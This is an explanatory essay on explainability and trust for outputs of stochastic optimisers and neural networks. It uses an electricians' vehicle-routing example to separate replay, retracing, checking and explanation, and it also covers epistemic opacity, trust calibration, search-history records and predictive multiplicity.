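# Explainability and trust when the outputs of learned and stochastic systems cannot be retraced

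## What it means to retrace, explain, check and trust an output

Explainability is the degree to which a person can understand why a computer system produced a particular output. The topic developed around two kinds of program that people struggle to follow. Neural networks and other *learned systems* get their behaviour from numerical parameters that training fits to data or feedback, so nobody wrote down the rules they apply. Many optimisation programs search for a good answer partly by chance, so even their programmers cannot foresee the result. People act on the outputs of both, such as credit decisions, X-ray readings and delivery schedules.

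Research on making such answers intelligible is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, and has had both funding and legal support. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, mentions a research programme that the US defence agency DARPA ran from 2017 to 2021. He also notes that the European Union's data protection regulation, which became law in May 2018, provides for a "right to explanation", though scholars dispute its scope.

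Much of this work assumes that people need to see how an answer came about before they can reasonably trust it. This is plausible but may be false, since most people who trust a pocket calculator could not say how it multiplies. Whether the assumption holds depends on what "see how" and "trust" mean, and each has several meanings.

### The electricians' routes

Liu, Marriott and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction*, studied trust in optimisation software by presenting volunteers with a version of the vehicle routing problem. A company sends electricians from a central depot to customers, and each electrician returns to the depot after the last job. Each job takes a known time and must happen within the customer's time window, such as ten to noon. Someone must decide which electrician visits which customers, and in what order, to meet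 every time window and minimise the total driving distance. The problem is easy to state but hard to solve for more than a handful of customers.

The difficulty depends partly on the number of candidate plans. A plan is an ordering of all the customers, divided into one stretch per electrician. For n customers and k electricians, there are n! × C(n+k−1, k−1) plans, where n! is the number of orderings and the binomial coefficient C is the number of ways to divide each ordering, including those that leave an electrician idle. Five customers and two electricians give 720 plans. The easy problems in the experiments of Liu and colleagues had eight customers and three electricians, which give about 1.8 million plans. Their hard problems had fifteen customers and four electricians, which give roughly a million billion. A program that rated a million plans per second would take about two seconds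 to rate every plan for an easy problem and about 34 years for a hard one.

The set of all candidate plans is the *search space*. A *constraint* is a condition on plans, such as a customer's time window, and a plan that meets every constraint is a *feasible solution*. The documentation of OptaPlanner, an open-source planning program, separates hard constraints, which a plan must not break, from soft ones, which it should avoid breaking if possible. The time windows here are hard. The *objective value* of a plan is the number that measures how good it is, here the total distance, and the *optimum* is the feasible solution with the lowest total. Drechsler, Plump and Berger, in *Explanation in Bio-inspired Computing* (2025), define the task as finding the x in a search space S for which f(x) is smallest, where f is a function that assigns a value to each member of S. With hard constraints, S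 contains only the feasible plans.

A *solver* is a program that searches for a good solution. On large problems it usually finds only a near-optimal one, since trying every option takes too long. A *stochastic optimiser* is a solver that makes random choices as it searches, so two runs on the same customers can return different plans. The same office could also use a learned system, such as a neural network that predicts from past jobs how long each visit will take, and the solver would then plan with those predictions.

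### Replaying, retracing, explaining, checking

Suppose the solver returns a plan of 212 kilometres that gives Customer F, who lives in the north of the city, to the electrician who spends the day in the south. The dispatcher finds this odd and has four options. She can replay the output by running the solver again to see whether the same plan comes out. She can try to retrace it by following the computation that put F on the southern route. She can ask someone to explain why F was put there. Or she can check the plan by testing whether it is any good, without examining the computation. Succeeding at one of these guarantees little about the others.

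Replaying an output means running the same computation again and getting the same result. Programs that use randomness can often be replayed, because they generally draw their "random" numbers from a deterministic formula that starts from a single number, the seed. Anyone who has the seed can regenerate the whole sequence, and *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) describes storing it as a common way to make experiments with randomised algorithms replicable. The code also has to stay the same, and López-Ibáñez, Branke and Paquete (2021), in *Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation*, suggest that researchers may sometimes need to supply the entire computing environment, even the hardware.

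Planning software illustrates the limits of exact replay. Under the strict standard in *Running the solver*, the manual for the planning program Timefold, two runs with the same data and configuration must have the same result at every step. In the default mode documented on the *Enum EnvironmentMode* page of OptaPlanner, another planning program, two runs on one computer execute the same code in the same order and yield the same plan, unless the user sets the solver to stop after a fixed time. In that case, if the machine is much busier on the second run, the solver gets through less of its search and may return a different plan.

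Replaying a learned system can fail to reproduce its output even without random sampling. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its operator can switch off random sampling so that the model always picks the highest-scoring token. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of the model Qwen3-8B in this mode, with one fixed prompt. When the prompt ran in a batch with seven copies of itself, the text departed from the original at token 58, but in batches of 32 and 128 it did not. This single sweep shows that such a divergence can happen, but not how often. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes such divergence to numerical precision. Computers round, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, which may be enough to change which of two nearly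 tied tokens scores higher.

Even a perfect replay does not explain to the dispatcher why customer F is on the southern route. Suppose a crude solver draws a million plans at random, discards the infeasible ones and keeps the shortest of the rest. If the seed is recorded, rerunning the solver will always return the same 212-kilometre plan. F is on the southern route because draw number 418,233 happened to put F there and no feasible draw was shorter. That is the full causal history, and it contains no reason for serving F from the south. A replay is still useful to a programmer who needs to reproduce a bug, or to an auditor who needs to establish what the program actually returned.

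Retracing is more demanding. It means following the steps that led to the output and seeing why each one supports it, as a teacher does with a pupil's long division. The random solver's steps are all trivial, since it only draws plans, measures them and compares them, and a very patient person could follow every one. But the steps would only support the claim that this plan was the best of a million draws. They would reveal little about whether it is a good plan for these customers, which is what the dispatcher wanted to know.

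Checking starts from the output rather than the process that produced it. Someone can check a completed sudoku without having seen it solved, by confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9 once and that the printed digits are unchanged. It doesn't matter whether the solver reasoned, guessed or copied the answer, because these conditions are all that a correct solution has to meet.

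A routing plan can be checked only in part. Its feasibility is as easy to test as a completed sudoku. An electrician who leaves the depot at 8:00, drives 20 minutes, works for an hour and drives another 25 minutes arrives at 9:45, and the next customer's window is either open then or not. The total distance is a sum, so a user can also tell which of two feasible plans is shorter and therefore better. But inspecting a plan does not reveal whether a still shorter one exists among the million billion alternatives. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that users who know the problem can readily compare two solutions but may find it hard to recognise the best one. Drechsler and colleagues likewise write that a user of such an optimiser can confirm the result, though usually not its optimality. Whether a plan is checkable therefore depends on the property being checked.

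The outputs of learned systems vary in how easily they can be checked. A radiologist can sometimes confirm that an image contains a tumour without knowing why the network classified it that way. When a loan is refused because a model predicts default, there may be no way to check the prediction, since the applicant never gets the chance to repay.

An explanation answers a why-question, and it need not come from the computation it is about. The dispatcher might move F to the northern route on paper and find that the northern electrician would then arrive too late at customer C. This is a good explanation of why F belongs in the south, but it doesn't describe what the random solver did, because the solver never compared the two routes for F. An account constructed after the fact, usually by simpler means than the system itself uses, is a *post-hoc explanation*. It can be right about the output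 but leave out the process or describe it wrongly.

Müller argues that people who ask "why?" about a decision want a justification in terms of reasons, not just its causes. A rejected credit applicant learns nothing useful from a list of the multiplications behind the decision. In the electricians' case, the cause is draw number 418,233, but the dispatcher would rather have the justification, which is customer C's time window.

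### Opacity

Philosophers of science call a process that cannot be retraced *epistemically opaque*. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) uses the term for simulations, whose calculations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice. It defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if, at that time, X does not know all the elements of the process that are epistemically relevant. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

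Which elements are relevant, and what does it take to know them? Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, answer with two substitutions. They treat the computation as an argument that leads from premises to a result, so that the relevant elements become the steps of a justification. Then they take "does not know" apart. A process is opaque to X, in their final version, if X "doesn't have access to and can't survey all of the steps" of that justification. Access fails when the steps vanish before anyone can look at them, or are too many to remember. Surveying a justification means checking it step by step in a finite time, and a person with every step in front of her may still be unable to do that. (The definition joins the two failures with an "and", but their discussion makes it plain that either will do.)

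The routing solver can fail in both ways. If it overwrites each candidate plan with the next, the dispatcher has no access to the search. Logging the plans gives her access, but the file might have ten million lines. At one line per second and eight hours a day, she would need about 347 working days to read it. Beisbart (2021) recounts in *Opacity thought through* that the idea of surveyability comes from a similar problem in mathematics. Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, that four colours suffice for any map, relied on a computer to establish a property of more than a thousand configurations. No mathematician could do that by hand in a reasonable time, so the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko called the proof unsurveyable.

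Beisbart himself finds both definitions too narrow. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every computation in a simulation and has checked them all. Nothing is inaccessible or unsurveyable to her. Yet she may not grasp how the steps hang together, and she may have no idea what would have happened had one of them gone differently. She has the knowledge and lacks the understanding. Beisbart therefore proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that it is difficult for humans to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. (San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, also defends the view that opacity comes in degrees.)

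This objection seems right, at least for a dispatcher's purposes. Susan could read the ten million lines and certify that the solver added every distance correctly and never kept a longer plan by mistake. To say what the plan would look like if customer F cancelled, she might still have to run the solver again, like everyone else. Durán and Formanek's version has a clear test, since it is usually plain whether someone can work through a set of steps. But passing that test is only half of retracing, which also requires seeing why the steps support the result.

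These authors all tie opacity to a person, or at least to what people can do. Humphreys remarks that one reader of a proof needs a step that another finds too trivial to mention. Durán and Formanek make the same point with a half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits. Someone who knows how it works may take its result as justified, and someone who knows the whole processor this well could justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", though the program is opaque to most people. The time t in the definition also matters. *Update Opacity* (2026) points out that a clinician may have the documentation of a software update at hand but no realistic possibility of reading it during acute care.

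Opacity depends on the person, who may face three kinds of obstacle: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Jenna Burrell gave this now standard classification in 2016, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) summarises it. The obstacles call for different remedies. If the vendor of the routing solver refuses to release the code, the dispatcher's obstacle is secrecy, which a contract or a court could end. Doboszewski and Elder mention COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending. Proprietary restrictions make it a black box to outsiders, although its documentation indicates that complexity is not the obstacle. If the vendor publishes the code but the dispatcher lacks the training to read it, she could take a course or hire someone who can read it.

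Disclosing how a system works or training the people who use it will not reduce the number of steps they would have to retrace. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that even fully competent people may be unable to interrogate a learned model because it has too many nodes and weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that the designers of a neural network may not understand how it learns even though they have full access to its training, so limited access cannot be the only problem.

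A computation can also be large without being opaque. Nobody would want to add up a million distances by hand, but the total is not mysterious, because anyone who knows what a sum is can treat the million additions as one step, much as Durán and Formanek allow for the half-adder. Size prevents understanding when the steps cannot be grouped in this way.

Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who does not know how a system reached its output. Under "shallow" opacity, the affected person does not know, but the institution that runs the system could find out if it wanted to. Under "standard" opacity, the experts do not know either. Under "deep" opacity, experts could not find out even with their best efforts. The scheme is useful mainly as a warning that when a company says "the system decided", nobody may be able to explain the output, or the company may prefer not to investigate.

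### Trust, reliance and calibration

Durán and Formanek also argue that people can be justified in believing the results of a reliable process even when they cannot survey its steps. What it means to trust such a process is a separate question. The usual starting point is Lee and See's human factors review, *Trust in automation* (2004), which defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The dispatcher is in such a situation because she cannot tell whether 212 kilometres is close to the optimum, and if it is not, her company pays for the extra fuel. People do not need trust when they can easily check everything they care about. The reader of a completed sudoku, for example, is neither uncertain nor vulnerable once she has checked the 27 groups.

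Trust is an attitude, and *reliance* is behaviour, such as sending the electricians out on the routes in the plan. Lee and See stress the difference because other factors affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may also have little trust in a system but be obliged to rely on it. A dispatcher whose manager forbids changes to the plan will rely on it completely, so her behaviour doesn't show whether she trusts the solver.

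People can trust a system too much or too little. Lee and See use *calibration* for the correspondence between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation had malfunctioned, until it ran aground. In their example of distrust, some operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so undermined the benefits. *Resolution* is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A dispatcher who trusts a solver with near-optimal routes about as much as one whose routes are a third longer has poor resolution, whatever her average level of trust.

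Calibrated trust matches how well a system performs overall, but users rely on one output at a time. *Overreliance* is following a wrong output, and *underreliance* is rejecting a right one. Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. This is hard in routing. A dispatcher may know that her solver does well nine days out of ten but be unable to tell which day is the bad one. Her trust would then be well calibrated, but she would still be overrelying on the solver if she followed its output that day.

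Lee and See name three bases for trust. *Performance* is what the system does and has done, including how reliably it serves the user's goals. For the solver, this might be a year of records showing that its plans were shorter than those the dispatchers used to draw up by hand. The company has no such evidence on the first day. It can still lack it after a year if it knows only that no electrician ever arrived late, because even two hundred feasible plans in a row are no evidence that any of them was short.

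*Process* is how the system works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. A user can understand the method without retracing a run. The dispatcher may learn in ten minutes that the solver starts from some plan, repeatedly moves customers between routes and keeps the best result. That gives her some basis for judging whether the approach suits her problem. She has much less basis for that judgment if the vendor treats the method as a trade secret, or if training produced the search rule and nobody can describe it.

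*Purpose* is why the designers built the system, and the user has to judge whether she is using it as they intended. A solver that minimises total distance suits a company that wants to save fuel. It may suit the same company badly once the aim is to share the work fairly, because the shortest plan can leave one electrician with eleven customers and another with two. That plan would still pass every check of feasibility and distance. To recognise the problem, the dispatcher would need someone to have told her what the designers meant the solver to do.

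People also infer one basis for trust from another, for instance a sound method from a good record. Lee and See conclude that trust with several bases can be quite robust, while trust with only one can be volatile. When a solver is opaque, the dispatcher often knows little about its process, so she relies on its performance, which she can only partly judge. If she then finds customer F on the southern route and hasn't thought of customer C's time window, she may well give up on a solver that was right.

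## Why the results of stochastic optimisers are hard to explain

A dispatcher improving a set of routes by hand would probably make one small change at a time and keep whatever shortened the total. A program called a *hill climber* does the same. It starts from some plan and looks at its *neighbours*, the plans that differ from it by one small change, such as moving a single customer. It moves to a shorter neighbour and repeats this until no neighbour is shorter. A deterministic hill climber follows a single path from the first plan to the last, which is why Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*, consider such methods more interpretable than stochastic ones.

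The hill climber often stops too early, at a *local optimum*, a plan that is at least as short as all its neighbours but may be much longer than the true optimum. To reach a better plan from there, it might have to lengthen the routes first, which it never does. Drechsler and colleagues give escape from local optima as the main reason for adding randomness to a solver. Two common methods are simulated annealing, which works on one plan at a time, and genetic algorithms, which work on many.

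### Simulated annealing

Annealing a metal means heating it and cooling it slowly so that its atoms settle into an orderly, low-energy arrangement. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, turned this into a search method. They took the Metropolis algorithm, which physicists used to simulate matter at a fixed temperature, and replaced energy with the quantity to be minimised. They tested the method on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Their lists had up to several thousand cities, while exact methods at the time could handle a few hundred at most.

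To plan the electricians' routes, the solver starts with a feasible plan and a number T, the temperature, measured here in kilometres. It picks a customer at random, proposes moving that customer to a random place in the routes, and discards the proposal if it breaks a time window. Otherwise it computes d, the change in total distance. If d is zero or negative, the solver accepts the move. If d is positive, it accepts the move with probability exp(−d/T), by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and checking whether it is below that value. Then it lowers T slightly and proposes another move. It keeps a copy of the shortest plan so far and returns that copy at the end.

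Early in the run, when T is 10, the solver accepts a move that adds 5 kilometres with probability exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. Late in the run, when T has fallen to 1, the probability is exp(−5), or about 0.007. Larger detours become rare sooner. For a move that adds 20 kilometres, the probability falls from about 0.14 at T = 10 to about two in a billion at T = 1, so by the end the solver behaves almost like a hill climber, which accepts only improvements.

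Suppose simulated annealing produced the dispatcher's 212-kilometre plan. At some point in the run, the temperature T was 10, the current plan was 230 kilometres long, and customer F was on the northern route. The solver proposed moving F to the southern route, which would add 5 kilometres. It drew a random number, 0.43, and accepted the move because the number was below the acceptance probability of 0.61. The northern electrician then had some spare time before customer C, and over the next few thousand steps the solver used it to fit in two other customers, which saved 23 kilometres. If the draw had been 0.75, F would have stayed on the northern route at that step, and the run would have continued from a different plan.

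### A genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm keeps a *population* of plans and makes new ones from them. In a small example, three electricians serve eight customers, A to H. Electrician 1 works mainly in the north, 2 in the south and 3 in the east. If each electrician visits his customers in the order of their time windows, a plan can be a row of eight digits, each giving the electrician for one customer. The population has six plans, with lengths of 236, 241, 247, 252, 260 and 271 kilometres.

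The first step is *selection*. In a tournament, one common method, the solver draws two plans at random and makes the shorter one a parent. If it draws the plans of 241 and 260 kilometres, the 241-kilometre plan becomes Parent 1. In a second tournament, between the plans of 236 and 252 kilometres, the 236-kilometre plan becomes Parent 2.

*Recombination* cuts both parents at the same random place, here after customer D, and joins the first part of each to the second part of the other, which gives two children. *Mutation* then changes a digit at random. In the child below, it moves customer E from the eastern electrician to the southern one, an assignment that neither parent had.

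| Plan | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 241 km |
| Parent 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 236 km |
| Child after recombination | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 229 km |
| Child after mutation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 224 km |

The other child, with the first half of Parent 2 and the second half of Parent 1, is 250 kilometres long. The solver then breeds two more children from another pair of parents and copies the two shortest old plans unchanged, which brings the total back to six and completes one generation. Real runs are much larger. In an experiment Carlos Cotta describes in *Evo\* 2023 Late-Breaking Abstracts* (Mora and Esparcia-Alcázar, 2023), a genetic algorithm with tournament selection kept 100 candidate solutions and evaluated a million per run.

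### Four obstacles to an explanation

Both methods are easy to understand. A programmer could write the simulated annealing loop in an afternoon, and the dispatcher could learn how it works in less time. But individual results are hard to explain, for at least four reasons.

One reason is that chance decides which plans the solver visits. As with the crude solver that drew whole plans at random, F's place on the southern route traces back to a draw, here 0.43, that has nothing to do with electricians. But the acceptance rule favours shorter plans at every temperature, and on an easy problem nearly every sequence of draws may lead to the same plan. In that case no particular draw matters much, and the customers' locations and time windows explain the plan. On a harder problem, different draws may lead to plans of very different quality. A single run does not show which is the case, as Drechsler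 and colleagues point out, but repeated runs can.

Using a population adds another difficulty, because no single line of steps leads to the answer. In simulated annealing, each plan comes from the one before, however long the chain. The child in the table has two parents, four grandparents and up to eight great-grandparents. Seven generations back, it could have 128 ancestors, enough to include every plan in a starting population of 100. One can still trace a single digit. F's "2" came from Parent 2, which got it from one of its own parents, and so on back to a mutation or a random starting plan. But the child is short because of how its eight digits work together, and those digits came from different lines of ancestors.

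Selection complicates the explanation further. The 241-kilometre plan became a parent because it happened to be compared with a 260-kilometre plan, and it would have lost to the 236-kilometre one. A full account of the child's origins therefore has to include plans that left no descendants.

The dispatcher may also want to know why the solver chose this plan rather than the one she had in mind. The solver probably never compared the two. Fifteen customers on a single route can be visited in 15! orders, or about 1.3 trillion. A solver that evaluates a million of them, as many as in Cotta's experiment, covers fewer than one in a million. Even if the solver has tested a plan against all its neighbours, moving one customer elsewhere in the route gives only 196 other orders. Someone can measure the dispatcher's plan now and compare it with the solver's, which is how contrastive questions about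 a solution usually get an answer. The comparison would establish a new fact about the two plans, but it would not be a step in the solver's search.

Finally, the stated objective may not be what the user wanted. Bacardit and colleagues, in a paper in Mora and Esparcia-Alcázar's volume, observe that optimisers "only optimise the target function" and may exploit a loophole in it. Suppose a programmer lets the search pass through infeasible plans by adding 15 kilometres to a plan's total for each late arrival, and reaching customer F on time requires 20 kilometres of extra driving. The plan with the lowest total then reaches F late. Keeping hard constraints separate from the distance, as OptaPlanner does, prevents this. It does not help with goals that nobody wrote down, such as avoiding an electrician whom the dispatcher may know F's dog dislikes, and Bacardit and colleagues think it is often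 hard to write down every goal.

Only some of these obstacles come from randomness. A deterministic hill climber uses no random draws and no population, but it also compares its answer with very few alternatives. An exact method that proves its plan optimal accounts for every alternative, many of them in large groups, but its objective can still be wrong. Replacing a stochastic solver with a deterministic one would therefore make the search easier to follow, but it would not help justify the plan.

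### Why feasibility is easier to confirm than optimality

The dispatcher can check that a plan is feasible using only the plan and the customers' time windows. She could show that it is not optimal by finding one shorter feasible plan, but to confirm that it is optimal, she would need an argument that covers every plan she has not looked at.

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, has a precise version of this contrast for yes-or-no questions, such as "is there a round trip of at most 200 kilometres?" The class *NP* contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here "short" and "quickly" mean that the proof's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For the round trip, the proof is the trip itself. The class *coNP* contains the questions for which every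 "no" has such a proof. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every question in NP. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard. The electricians' problem is too, because the travelling salesman problem is the special case with one electrician and customers who are at home all day.

If every instance of an NP-hard problem had a short, quickly checkable proof of optimality, NP would equal coNP. The travelling salesman problem, with distances in whole metres, shows why. To prove that no trip of at most 200 kilometres exists, one could present the best trip, its length of, say, 205 kilometres, and the proof that it is the best. Every "no" answer to such a question would therefore have a short proof. Every question in NP can be translated into a question of this form, so every "no" in NP would have a short proof too, which is what NP = coNP means.

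Nobody knows whether that equation holds. Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026) lists the relation between the two classes as an open question. A proof that they differ would also settle the more famous question of whether P = NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly answer every question whose "yes" answer it can quickly check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes that question as unsolved and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

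Older arguments that such problems are hard often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a logic problem, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a faster algorithm, so those arguments no longer work. The algorithm's running time still grows faster than any fixed power of the number of variables, so P versus NP remains open. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard practical method for such logic problems. The argument about NP and coNP does not use the hypothesis.

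The result about NP and coNP concerns whether every instance has a short optimality proof, and many individual instances do have one. A paper by Daan van den Berg in Mora and Esparcia-Alcázar's volume provides examples from a version of the travelling salesman problem in which the cost of travelling from one city to another may differ from the cost of the way back. If the salesman only has to leave every city once and enter every city once, without making a single round trip, the task becomes the assignment problem, which has a fast exact method. Its cheapest solution usually consists of several separate loops, but in about 2 per cent of van den Berg's random problems with 100 cities it was a single loop. Every round trip is also a solution of the assignment problem, so in those cases the loop must be the cheapest round trip, and anyone can confirm this by running the fast method.

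NP-hardness describes how effort grows with problem size, and exact methods can often solve a problem with only fifteen customers and prove the answer optimal. Fortnow makes the similar point that even if P and NP differ, there may be solvers that work perfectly well on the problems people care about. The dispatcher's difficulty is that simulated annealing stops when it reaches its final temperature or time limit, and returns a plan without any proof that it is optimal. To learn how far the plan could be from the optimum, she needs something more, such as a lower bound on the route distance, computed by another method.

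### Recording the search

Ordinary solvers do not record the history of a run, though recording it would be a natural response to how tangled it is. Simulated annealing needs to store only the current plan and the best one, and a genetic algorithm needs only the current generation. Researchers usually study populations through summary statistics, such as the best, average and worst objective value in each generation, which leave out the individual plans.

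Drechsler and colleagues propose a data model that keeps them. It stores every plan of every generation with its objective value, and links each plan to the plans it came from. An *identity* link means the solver copied the plan unchanged, a *recombination* link leads to a parent, and a *mutation* link records a random change. The links can hold further details, such as the mutation rate. For the 224-kilometre child in the table, the record would contain recombination links to both parents and a mutation at customer E. A user can follow the links backwards to get the complete family tree of the final plan. The researchers built the model into EvoAl, an open-source optimisation framework, with fairly small changes to the existing code. They also connected it to a debugger, so a programmer can pause a run and step through it generation by generation.

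Drechsler and colleagues then suggest using the family tree to measure how much chance contributed to a result. An identity link involves no randomness. Recombination involves a little, because the child inherits what its parents already had, and mutation involves a lot, because it can introduce something entirely new. If these amounts were added up over the tree, one could say, for example, that the best plan has "a degree of 50% randomness" in its ancestry. They think this figure could indicate how reliable a result is and so support or undermine trust in it.

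This proposal is untested and includes no formula for combining the links, although the choice of formula would matter a great deal. Suppose the score were the share of generations in which something random happened to the plan or its ancestors. A plan that emerged in generation 50 after fifty random steps would score 100 per cent. If the solver then ran for fifty more generations without finding anything better and kept copying the same plan, the score would drop to 50 per cent, although the plan and the luck behind it had not changed. It is also unclear what a dispatcher should conclude from a high score. At most the measure shows how much the path depended on chance, not how good the plan is, since a solver that draws plans purely at random can find the optimum and a plan with few random changes in its ancestry can be mediocre.

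A *search trajectory network* shows the sequences of solutions that an optimiser's runs visit. Each node stands for a solution or a group of similar ones, and each arrow for a step that some run took between them. Zhou and colleagues describe such networks as a way to see how an algorithm progresses on a given problem, and Fyvie (2024), in *Explainability of non-deterministic solvers*, includes one for the Solomon benchmark, a standard collection of vehicle routing problems with time windows. The network is most useful when it combines several runs. If ten runs on the same customers start far apart and end at the same node, the result probably depends little on the particular random draws. If they end at ten different nodes, either at least some runs stopped short of the best plan or several plans are equally good. The objective values at the end nodes help to distinguish these cases.

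Fyvie goes further and looks for patterns in the trajectory. He uses principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which a large dataset varies most, to identify which variables contributed most to improvements at different stages of the search. He has applied this to staff rostering, among other problems. For the electricians, such an analysis might show that the total distance fell sharply around the time customer F moved south.

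However, a record of how the search produced a plan does not explain the reasons for the plan's choices. The family tree might correctly trace F's place on the southern route through forty generations to a random starting plan, but it does not include customer C's time window, which is why F belongs there. Zhou and colleagues similarly note that trajectory analysis emphasises how the search proceeds rather than why it arrived at specific solutions. The tree is also too big for a dispatcher to survey, since a run that evaluates a million plans can give it a million entries.

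Defenders of these records can reply that developers, not just dispatchers, have questions. If all 100 plans in generation 10 descend from one ancestor, a developer learns that the population lost its variety early and that later generations probably explored only a small part of the search space. If mutation links never lead to the eastern electrician, the mutation step may well have a bug. The reply seems convincing for such faults, because the records describe the process in which they occur. It is weaker on how much luck affected the result, because a family tree covers only one run, whereas a few repeated runs would show directly how much the results vary.

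Selection favours shorter plans, so if F's southern assignment survived for forty generations while the northern one died out, that is some evidence that the south is the better place for F. But a genetic algorithm passes on digits together, so F's "2" may have survived only because it was in the same plan as an excellent arrangement of G and H, much as a useless gene can spread through an animal population because it lies next to a useful one. To find out whether F's place matters, someone has to move F to the northern route, leave everything else unchanged, and check the effect on the distance and the time windows. That test requires the finished plan and the customers' data, but no record of the search.

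## Why the outputs of learned systems are hard to explain

Simulated annealing follows rules that someone wrote, even though its results depend on chance, whereas a neural network has no such rules to read. Suppose the electricians' company trains a network on its past jobs to predict how long each visit will take, and the solver uses the predictions to plan routes. The network predicts 100 minutes for customer F. A dispatcher who asks why F is on the southern route may now also have to ask why F's visit is expected to take so long, and nobody at the company wrote a rule that explains the prediction.

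### How training spreads what a network learns

A network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The weights and constants are the network's *parameters*. A network with ten inputs, two layers of 100 neurons and one output has 11,301 parameters. A clerk who needed ten seconds per multiplication could reproduce one of its predictions in about 31 hours. A language model with 27 billion parameters does roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, so even at one multiplication per second, each token would take about 850 years. In Durán and Formanek's terms, a person who has the parameters has access to every step but cannot survey them all.

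Size would matter less if training arranged the steps in meaningful groups, like the additions in a long sum, but it doesn't. Training starts from random weights and takes the past jobs one at a time or in small batches. For each job, the computer compares the predicted time with the actual one and calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller. Then it moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure is called *gradient descent*. One job in a house with old wiring can change thousands of weights, and the next job, in a new flat, changes many of the same ones.

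After training on a hundred thousand jobs, the network stores what it has learned about old wiring in how its weights work together, so an engineer who prints every weight will find no entry for old wiring. Researchers call this a *distributed representation*, in which a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many patterns.

### Two accurate models that disagree about one customer

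Training also involves chance, and a model with only two weights can illustrate its effect. The model predicts how many minutes a job will overrun, using the formula w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Here x₁ is 1 if the wiring is old and 0 if it is new, and x₂ is 1 if the home is large and 0 if it is small. In the company's records, every home with old wiring is large and every home with new wiring is small. Jobs in the large homes overran by 30 minutes, and jobs in the small homes did not overrun. Any two weights that add up to 30 fit these records perfectly.

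The random seed determines the two weights that training produces. Since x₁ and x₂ are equal in every record, gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. With one seed, the weights start at 14 and 2, and training adds 7 to each. With another, they start at 1 and 11, and training adds 9 to each. Customer H, who has old wiring in a small flat, then calls.

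| Seed | Weight for old wiring | Weight for large home | Old and large | New and small | Customer H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 9 | 30 min | 0 min | 21 min |
| Second | 10 | 20 | 30 min | 0 min | 10 min |

If the company books a longer slot whenever the predicted overrun exceeds 15 minutes, it books one for H under the first model but not under the second. No test on homes like those in the records could tell the two models apart.

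*Predictive multiplicity* occurs when models with about the same overall accuracy make different predictions for the same person. The models whose error is within a small tolerance of the best model's error form the *Rashomon set*, a name that goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) points out that any model that makes errors could in principle have made them about different people.

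Training data only loosely constrain many of the weights in a large network. For *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks for each of 20 combinations of a medical image collection and a network design. The networks in each group of 50 differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. Statistical tests could not distinguish the performance of 998 of the 1,000 networks from that of the best in their group. But networks in the same group sometimes disagreed about individual patients. One group of blood cell classifiers gave conflicting predictions for 1.2 per cent of the images, and one group of breast ultrasound classifiers did so for 50 per cent.

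The 50 per cent figure makes the networks seem less consistent than they are, because an image counts as unstable if even one of the fifty networks gives a different result from the rest. The networks may also not be equally good. In one ultrasound group, accuracy varied by up to 16 per cent, so some of those networks may be worse and the test set too small to prove it. Still, the experiment changed only the starting weights of one layer, and this changed the diagnosis for some patients.

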